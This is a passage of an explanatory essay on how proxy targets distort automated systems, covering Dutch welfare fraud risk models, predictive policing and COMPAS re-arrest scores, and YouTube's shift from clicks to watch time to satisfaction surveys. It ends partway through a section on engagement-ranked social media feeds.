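Robodebt and MiDAS at least started from a discrepancy in the person's own records. A risk score does not require one, because it uses the outcomes of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to have broken the rules.

The Dutch tax authorities used a learned model of this kind to help select parents for checks on childcare benefits. Its inputs included income and whether the parent was a Dutch national. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The scandal pushed families into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

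Not all of this can be attributed to the model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues note in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that it remains unclear how large a role the model played, and that it was only one of the ways officials selected parents for investigation. A risk score can explain why officials investigated one family and not another, but officials still had to decide that the family had committed fraud.

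Braun and colleagues obtained much better evidence about Rotterdam, which ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a learned model from 2017 to 2021. The model used 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The training label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found fraud, so the data reflected whom officials had chosen to investigate. In an average year, the city selected about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people for investigation.

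To test the effect of individual characteristics, the researchers made copies of the training data in which they changed only one input. For example, they scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman. Being a woman, being young, having poor Dutch, being a parent and struggling financially each raised a person's score. The researchers did not have data on the model's accuracy for each group, so they could not say whether the differences in scores matched real differences in fraud.

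The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. For example, if random checks found fraud in 10 out of 100 cases, the model would find it in 15, and the city would still investigate 85 innocent people. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. Auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

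### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. It used 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications with high scores went to an investigator, who decided whether anything was wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

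Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was trained to predict whether an application deserved investigation, a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzed the model using results the city supplied. Among applicants whose applications were sound, the first version flagged 44% of those who were not Dutch and 26% of those who were. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (40%) than non-Dutch ones (33%), so which group it seemed to treat unfairly depended on the measure.

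Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation and more weight to those in which a Western applicant had. In tests on earlier applications, this removed most of the difference by nationality. The city said in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

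In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in a live pilot, and the earlier gains disappeared. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations while finding problems at about the same rate as caseworkers had. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, but the detailed analysis did not appear until 2025.

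More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city therefore probably set the score threshold too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed that problem but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. With so few applications, chance may account for part of the reversal.

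After the city ended the pilot and went back to caseworkers, the process was still unfair. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### When data matching is useful

Governments have good reasons to compare records. An audit described in Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) found that after March 2020 Michigan overpaid more than $6 billion in unemployment benefits on claims it should have flagged for review as potentially fraudulent. No agency can investigate every claim closely, and a mismatch between records is often a better reason to check a claim than a caseworker's hunch.

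Officials defended Robodebt on similar grounds. According to the Canberra Times' *DHS resists calls to restore staff to robo debt program in Senate hearing*, Jason McNamara, a manager at the Department of Human Services, told a Senate inquiry that information from third parties was accurate "in the vast majority of cases" and that what recipients had first reported was not. But an employer's annual total can be accurate without showing how much a person earned in a particular fortnight. The total justified asking for payslips, and the department had previously obtained that kind of detail before raising a debt.

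Matching also finds less debt per file once an agency has reviewed the most suspicious cases. Robodebt's first stage covered 866,857 discrepancies over three financial years, and staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files a year in that period. The royal commission thought those reviews had probably recovered most of the money at stake, since staff had picked the most suspicious cases. The promised savings depended on the remaining files also containing large debts.

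The case for using a risk score depends on how much better it is than simpler ways of choosing people to check. An agency can learn this by also checking a random sample. Rotterdam's model was slightly better than chance and Amsterdam's was barely better than caseworkers, though neither result rules out a better model.

The accuracy a flag needs depends on its consequences. A request for one missing payslip does little harm to someone who has done nothing wrong. Dutch investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Robodebt and MiDAS needed far greater accuracy than either Dutch city's model because they could impose a debt or a fraud penalty before anyone had checked the facts.

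## Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model was trained only on cases that officials had chosen to investigate, and software that forecasts crime has a similar weakness. Police know about offenses that people report or officers come across, and they make arrests in only some of these cases. Place-based systems such as PredPol use police records to forecast where crime will occur, so that officers can patrol there. Person-based scores such as COMPAS estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again, and judges may consider them when deciding whether to release a defendant.

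### From an offense to an arrest

An offense enters police data only if someone reports it or an officer notices it. Victims and witnesses make around 80% of reports and police on the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a 2019 federal report in which only 41% of violent crime victims had gone to the police.

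The police then decide whether to record the complaint and how to classify it. Some departments follow an FBI rule that counts only the most serious offense in an incident, so a burglary that ends in a killing is counted only as a murder.

Finally, the police have to identify and arrest someone. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analyzed police data from 16 US states and found that about half of recorded assaults and a quarter of recorded robberies led to an arrest. If victims report 41 out of 100 assaults and police make an arrest in half of those cases, the arrest records contain about 20 of the 100.

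Police presence can add cases to arrest data that would otherwise go unrecorded. People don't report their own drug possession, so the number of recorded cases depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they search. Arrest data can also include wrongful arrests, which record offenses that the arrested person did not commit.

If the police recorded the same fraction of crimes everywhere, arrests would understate crime but still rank neighborhoods correctly, so the missing cases would do little harm to a forecast. The ranking becomes unreliable when that fraction varies between places or groups of people.

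### PredPol and drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, used the type, place and time of past incidents to mark boxes of about 500 by 500 feet for officers to patrol. Its published algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. The estimated crime rate in a box at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's baseline rate and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier incident. Every incident raises the estimate by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and ω also sets how quickly the increase fades. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that the estimate predicts where police will learn of incidents, which may differ from where crime happens.

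In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

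The researchers then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In another simulation, they assumed police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and other areas grew.

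Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the simulation used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. About 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and earlier research suggested that most drug use takes place indoors. The simulation is good evidence about drug records, but it does not show that PredPol had the same effect with the burglaries and car thefts it was normally used to forecast.

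### How patrols create their own evidence

Suppose two districts, East and West, have equal crime, but the police start with 11 recorded incidents in East and 10 in West. Each day they send their only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and it finds a new incident on half of the days. After 100 days the patrol has found 50 incidents, all in East, so East has 61 on record and West still has 10.

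East now appears to have six times as much crime as West. The patrol's findings would seem to confirm the forecast, because nobody has looked in West. Collecting more data in the same way would make the error larger.

Ensign and colleagues studied a less extreme rule, in which an officer chooses a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded incidents. They model the records as an urn of balls, with one color for each district. The officer draws a ball to choose a district, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same color if he or she finds an incident there.

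If crime is equal in both areas, each area's share of patrols eventually settles, but not necessarily at half. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With 11 and 10 incidents, East's long-run share averages 52%, but could easily be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding an incident in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually receives all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues consider an allocation fair if it is proportional to crime, which would give the first district about 48% of patrols.

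Reports from residents reduce this problem because they can come from places the police did not visit. The table applies the paper's formula to the same two districts, assuming that both reports and patrol findings match the true crime rates.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 10% district |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents the complete runaway, but some distortion remains until patrol findings no longer count. Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the inputs can remove the loop without changing the forecasting software, for example by giving less weight to incidents that patrols find in places they visit more often.

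### Field evidence from Los Angeles and Plainfield

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler looked for these effects in a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. Random assignment determined whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which had. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

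The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but more crimes also occurred there, so arrests per crime were about the same or lower. Total arrests in each division did not rise.

This trial is the best direct evidence against the claim that PredPol made arrests more racially biased, but it compared PredPol with human analysts, whose maps may also have been biased. Brantingham and colleagues say the trial cannot show whether arrests in general were biased. It was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Each division used the algorithm's maps on some days and the analysts' maps on others, chosen at random, so any gradual distortion of the records could have affected both.

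The results do not necessarily conflict with the Oakland simulation. The Los Angeles trial forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Police mostly discover drug possession themselves. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that leave officers more discretion.

A system can also make poor forecasts without any feedback loop. Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol's software but, according to city officials, never used it to direct patrols. The Markup compared 23,631 of the software's predictions from 2018 with crimes later reported to the police and found that fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5% (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023).

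That rate makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the period, so the success rate would have been about 1.4% even if each crime had matched one prediction. The software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which is a more useful measure. The Markup considered this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Its comparison also used only reported crimes, so it could not count correct predictions of unreported ones.

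### Training on victims' reports

Using only victims' reports would largely remove the feedback loop caused by patrols finding more crime, but it would leave the differences in who reports. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 of them in one district and 40 in the other. A system trained on those reports would send 60% of patrols to the first district. The error would not necessarily grow, but it would last as long as the reporting rates differed.

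The neighborhoods this would affect are hard to predict. A 2012 federal report, cited by The Markup, found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income victims. But *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research in which people were more willing to report crimes when they considered the police just and legitimate. Patrols that damage that trust could reduce reporting in the neighborhoods they visit most.

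*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's pattern of reports with those of areas with similar crime records. Unusual patterns could help auditors decide where to look, but the paper cautions that they are not estimates of unreported crime. National victim surveys cover unreported crime, but Lum and Isaac note that the surveys provide little information about individual neighborhoods.

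Simulations have the same problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models Baltimore and assumes that the police database includes every crime that occurred, which the paper acknowledges is untrue.

### COMPAS and re-arrest

COMPAS is a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida, among other places. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. A false positive here is a defendant rated high-risk whom police did not arrest again during the follow-up period.

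Defenders replied that COMPAS was calibrated, since people with the same score had similar re-arrest rates regardless of race. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' re-arrest rates differ. Amsterdam faced a similar choice between measures of fairness in its welfare fraud model.

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute evaluated the score against re-arrest, which can differ from reoffending. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit another offense, but police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and three quarters in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 20% and 30%. A score perfectly calibrated for re-arrest will rate the second group as riskier, although its members are no more likely to reoffend.

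Using arrests to measure crime also affects how researchers count mistakes. The data records a person who reoffends without getting caught as someone who didn't reoffend, so a high risk score for that person counts as a false positive. The inputs have the same problem, because a defendant's earlier arrests are an incomplete record of earlier offenses. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done after release.

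### Arrests for violent crime

One proposed solution is to judge risk scores only by arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion than with drug or traffic offenses. To test how reliable those arrests are, Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender whom the police had recorded as Black or White. The table shows the share of recorded incidents that led to an arrest.

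| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, especially for robbery and assault. Studies of drug offenses usually find the opposite. Much of the difference came from where the crimes occurred. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each of these areas, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

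Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or that communities that trust the police less may cooperate less with investigations. Differences in how departments record crimes could also contribute, since some may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest. The data include only crimes known to the police, so they do not give the chance of arrest for all offenses.

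A score trained on arrests across Tennessee could therefore underestimate the risk of violence among people in Memphis. It could also underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders, because few rapes lead to an arrest. Correcting scores on the assumption that arrests always overstate Black offending could make these errors worse.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that, under label bias, adding a feature to a model can improve its predictions of the proxy but worsen its predictions of the true outcome. The common practice among developers of giving a model every available input, expecting it to ignore any that do not help, can therefore fail.

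Developers should leave out an extra feature Z if, among people with the same existing features X, its correlation with the true outcome Y and its correlation with the proxy Y′ have opposite signs. The mean squared error in predicting Y is then no higher than with Z included. This holds when the model's prediction is linear in Z, and the paper also gives a more general condition.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If the neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense was more likely to lead to an arrest. They are still more likely to be arrested again. Among people with the same number of past arrests, living in a heavily policed neighborhood is therefore positively correlated with re-arrest but negatively correlated with reoffending.

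Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which behavior, arrests and the level of policing are all normally distributed with variance 1. The mean squared errors below use their settings and assume that neighborhood has no effect on behavior. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.00 for either behavior or arrests.

| Inputs to a model trained on arrests | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behavior |
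|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding neighborhood makes the model look better by the only measure the developer can observe, but the model becomes worse at predicting behavior than one that gives everyone the same score.

The researchers also used 25,918 real felony cases from a large US county. The data included age, past arrests, location and later arrests, but not actual reoffending, which the researchers had to simulate. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people. Including it helped when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

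Health data offer a better test because they include a more direct measure of the goal. Using a synthetic version of the data from the Impact Pro study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with past costs and demographic details and one without. The model without them identified more patients with at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, at every program size they tested.

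Extra features generally help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, so these results do not mean that simpler models are always better. But developers need to know something about how police make arrests before they can tell whether the difference is random in this way.

### Rules and deployments in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban applies to predictions about individuals, so it does not generally cover systems like PredPol that predict where crime will happen. A score that uses more than profiling could also fall outside the ban, even if it is trained to predict re-arrest.

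Britain, which is outside the EU, is expanding police use of AI. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a West Midlands Police model for predicting knife crime as an example of a deployed system, and warns that arrest is a poor proxy for offending. In June, IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported plans for a national hub to speed up investigations and automate paperwork, which could free up 3,000 officers. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that police also plan to share far more intelligence between forces and are developing analysis tools with the software company Palantir.

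Many of these uses do not involve forecasting crime, but pooled records would still reflect each force's recording practices. The civil liberties group Liberty wants a ban on police AI systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* also calls for mandatory independent testing and a regulator to enforce the rules.

Several police departments in the United States stopped using PredPol years ago. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Milpitas, California, dropped it in 2014 and that nearby Richmond later canceled its contract. It also describes Oakland's decision not to adopt predictive policing. Plainfield and Elgin, Illinois, also stopped using the software. Elgin's police chief wrote that officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

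PredPol's maker planned to close at the end of 2023, but some of its customers could continue data-driven patrols. SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired its engineers and began moving customers to its own patrol management system. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought PredPol's crime prediction code. It had already acquired HunchLab, another predictive policing product, in 2018.

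Newark, New Jersey, relied less on patrols when it used forecasts. The city's analysis compared crime records with land use and found that many aggravated assaults occurred in vacant lots. A housing organization used the results to decide which lots to develop first, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Those changes could reduce crime without sending more officers to find it, so they would not create the feedback loop that patrols can.

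## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

Since 2011 YouTube has twice changed what its recommendation system is designed to maximize. It replaced clicks with viewing time in 2012, and about five years later it added predictions of viewer satisfaction. These measures are objectives, unlike medical costs or arrests. The system chooses which videos people see, so it influences the clicks and viewing time it later learns from.

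### Clicks and views

Cristos Goodrow, now a vice president of engineering, took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. The team was using machine learning to maximize clicks, and the number of views grew rapidly. In an example from Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. If the viewer clicked on four such videos before finding the footage, the system counted five successful views, compared with one if the viewer found it immediately.

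A click showed that a title and thumbnail were appealing, but not that the video was good. YouTube's team noticed the problem when people hopped quickly from one video to the next. Rachel Alves, a YouTube product manager, said users also complained that their home feeds were full of "sensational or off-putting videos", according to Social Media Today's summary of her talk.

### Watch time

On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its suggestions. It did the same for search in October, according to its announcement at the time. Goodrow's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) reports that views immediately fell by 20%. Some creators called to say the site was broken, including one who had quit a job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos.

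The effect on total viewing time is less clear. YouTube wrote in August 2012 that it had risen immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time had fallen, although the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fall by 20%, time per view must rise by 25% to keep total time constant, and Softpedia's figures show a rise of only 17%. But the two percentages may cover different periods, and Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views. YouTube had the records, but it also had an interest in making the change look successful.

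That fall, chief executive Salar Kamangar and other managers set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. The Information reported that employees were told this goal mattered more than revenue and would guide every major decision. YouTube reached it in 2016. Goodrow wrote in *You know what's cool?* (2017) that the milestone represented people's enjoyment of the videos. The added viewing also gave YouTube more opportunities to show ads, whether or not viewers thought they had spent the time well.

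### How the model estimated watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described the software behind this stage. One neural network narrowed YouTube's catalog to a few hundred candidates for each viewer, and a second ranked them. The second network learned from impressions (occasions when YouTube showed someone a video) and from whether the person clicked.

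A standard model of this kind (logistic regression) learns the odds of a click, which is the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. Covington and colleagues changed the weights. Each clicked impression counted in proportion to the time the person spent watching, and each unclicked impression counted once. For a video with N impressions, k clicks and viewing times Tᵢ, the model therefore learns:

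odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k) = (average watch time per impression) / (1 − p)

Here p is the click rate, k/N. People click on only a small share of what they see, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time. The table shows the effect for two hypothetical videos.

| | Misleading video | Accurate video |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 20 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 10 |
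| Ordinary odds of a click | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Odds weighted by watch time | 0.056 | 0.204 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A system that ranked by clicks would place the misleading video well above the accurate one, while the weighted model scores the accurate one nearly four times as high. The approximation slightly favors videos with high click rates. It overstates watch time by 11% at a 10% click rate and would double it at 50%.

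### What watch time rewarded by mistake

Ranking by watch time penalized videos that people abandoned, but it counted an evening someone regretted the same as one they enjoyed. Goodrow gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said the measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

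YouTube warned creators in 2012 that making longer videos would not necessarily help, because viewers might leave. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* later described creators doing so anyway. One creator, Ko, found that viewers stayed longer with longer videos. The recommendation system was only part of the reason, because videos over ten minutes could also carry several ads.

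In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Watch time then rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with not demoting them. The recommendation system had therefore not been maximizing even its own proxy, watch time. This may be because it estimated the viewing that would follow each recommendation but did not account for people gradually coming to YouTube less often.

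### Adding satisfaction

Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, began thinking about satisfaction after watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was good but realized that YouTube's data contained almost nothing about how much a viewer liked a video. According to a 2017 news agency story carried by Arab News, YouTube began using satisfaction surveys in its recommendations that January, but a spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the change came in 2016.

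By late 2017 YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. In one version, it asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". By 2021 it was asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five.

Most people never rate most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating each person would give. The model learns from the survey answers YouTube receives and from information about the viewer and the video. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and compares them with the predictions.

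*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how a model can use such predictions to rank videos. The model separately predicts engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals (when a user rejects a suggestion). It then multiplies the predictions, each with a weight that engineers set by hand.

The weights given to watch time and satisfaction can decide which video ranks first. As a simplified example, suppose a video's score is its predicted minutes watched multiplied by its predicted star rating. A video with 10 minutes and 3 stars scores 30, while one with 6 minutes and 4.5 stars scores 27. If engineers give satisfaction more weight by squaring the stars, the second video wins by about 122 to 90. Viewing data can't determine the right weight, because that depends on how much watch time YouTube is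 willing to give up for better ratings.

Engagement and satisfaction can improve together. In a live test on YouTube, the best version of the new model raised the engagement measure by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07% compared with a smaller model of the older design. Some of the gain in ratings came from size alone, since a larger version of the older design raised them by 1.89%.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected for a bias in clicks. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model trained on clicks can learn to repeat its earlier rankings instead of predicting what viewers prefer. They trained a small additional network to estimate the effect of position and left that effect out when ranking new videos. In a live test, this raised engagement by 0.24%.

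### What the surveys can miss

Survey answers are closer to what YouTube wants than clicks are, but they come from an unusual group of people. On another video platform, fewer than 2% of users clicked on a satisfaction questionnaire, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026).

Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and half of them like it. If 4% of the satisfied viewers answer a survey but only 1% of the others do, YouTube receives 20 good ratings and 5 bad ones, and the video appears to please 80% of its audience. Checking predictions against held-back survey answers would not reveal the error, because those answers also come disproportionately from satisfied viewers. *USM* (2024), a paper on surveys in a short-video feed, tries to correct for this by also predicting who will respond.

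The wording of the survey question matters too. Goodrow acknowledged in 2017 that people report satisfaction with videos claiming the moon landings were faked, and YouTube executives accepted that such answers would lead the system to recommend the videos more widely. Likes have the same weakness. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that recent videos from Red ​Ice TV, a channel critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Organized groups can also distort feedback, as when users angry about YouTube's policies piled dislikes onto the company's year-in-review video in 2018.

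When viewers are asked can also change their answers. A question right after a video captures the immediate experience, while YouTube's 2017 question allowed up to a week for second thoughts. Even then, someone might rate ten videos well and still regret spending the whole evening on them.

YouTube was still looking for a better measure in 2019. Bergen and Shaw reported that it had introduced two internal metrics, total time on the site (including time spent on comments) and "quality watch time", but had not decided how the second would work. Both metrics also influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators.

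### Overriding the proxy

In 2019 YouTube began demoting what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. Examples include conspiracy theories and false cures for cancer. Human evaluators rate videos for accuracy, intolerance and potential harm, and YouTube uses their ratings to train a model that scores the rest of the site. YouTube can demote a low-quality video however much its audience likes it. Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction is the system's most important consideration "after responsibility".

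YouTube says the change led to a 70% drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people did not subscribe to. This figure excludes viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. In 2021 the company said such recommendations made up well below 1% of viewing, and it aimed for less than 0.5% of all views. If 0.5% also applied to viewing time, it would equal five million of the billion hours watched each day.

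Goodrow denies that borderline videos are unusually engaging, noting that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos. But a personalized system can recommend a video only to the few people who are likely to keep watching, so the video does not have to be popular with everyone.

### Did recommendations lead people to extreme videos?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2018 that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2019) found some support for this. Many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels, and viewers could reach extreme channels by following recommendations. However, people whose views were already changing might have moved to those channels anyway.

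Ledwich and Zaitsev reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. They examined about 800 political channels and found that recommendations favored mainstream and politically neutral ones. A later audit of nine political topics in Germany also found that YouTube favored popular, mainstream videos, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024).

Neither 2019 study used personalized recommendations, which most regular users see. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) tested these with 100,000 automated accounts that first watched videos of a particular political leaning. Recommendations from extremist or conspiratorial channels increased, especially for accounts that had watched far-right videos. So YouTube may favor mainstream videos overall while still offering more extreme ones to people who already watch them.

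Unlike automated accounts, which follow a script, real viewers can ignore recommendations. Studies of actual viewing suggest that recommendations played a fairly small role in leading people to extreme videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reviews two of these studies. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) used large-scale browsing records and found that most viewers of extreme videos had gone to them directly or through links from other sites. Chen and colleagues (2023) combined viewing records with a survey and found that the audience for extremist channels was mainly people who already had high levels of racial or gender resentment.

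This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not routinely turn ordinary viewers into extremists, but weaker evidence about people who were already sympathetic to extremist views. Someone who now visits a channel directly may have first found it through a recommendation years earlier, and an effect that is small on average can still be large for a few people. Chen's team also collected its data after YouTube began demoting borderline videos, so its results provide little evidence about the system that Tufekci criticized.

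### What YouTube optimizes now

YouTube currently gives its system two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in a 2025 interview that the company wants to know how people feel about the time they spend, according to Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*.

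In an interview that YouTube published on September 1, 2026, Beaupré said the aim is now long-term value, which YouTube judges by whether people come back and feel the platform was worth their time. Beaupré said no single metric is a good indicator of this, since someone may keep watching a video for a payoff that never comes. The weight YouTube gives each metric also varies by person and situation. Viewing time may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where it takes less effort.

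Using several measures makes it harder for a creator to succeed by exploiting just one, but it also makes the system harder for outsiders to check. PPC Land noted that the interview came with no supporting data and that the interviewer was a YouTube employee. Returning to the site is an ambiguous sign, since people return out of habit as well as satisfaction.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), an outside study, tested whether users can correct bad recommendations. Automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then tried different ways of getting rid of it. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average, while the dislike button removed fewer. In a survey of US adults who use YouTube, about 94% knew about the dislike button, but almost 44% did not know that "Not interested"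 existed.

These results concern control over recommendations, not satisfaction. The 3.07% gain in survey ratings that Zhao and colleagues reported is more direct evidence, but it comes from Google engineers and compares two ranking models over a short test. To learn whether viewers have become more satisfied since 2012, outsiders would need survey answers from before and after each change. In 2017 YouTube was not releasing satisfaction data even for individual videos.

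## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have the same problem as YouTube, but they have more kinds of behavior to count, including likes, shares, emoji reactions and comments. A feed ranked by engagement treats all of these as signs of what people want to see. Comments are an especially doubtful sign, because people often comment on posts they dislike.

### How a feed scores a post

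Such a feed typically gives each post a score for each viewer. A model predicts the probability p that the viewer will take each possible action. The software multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

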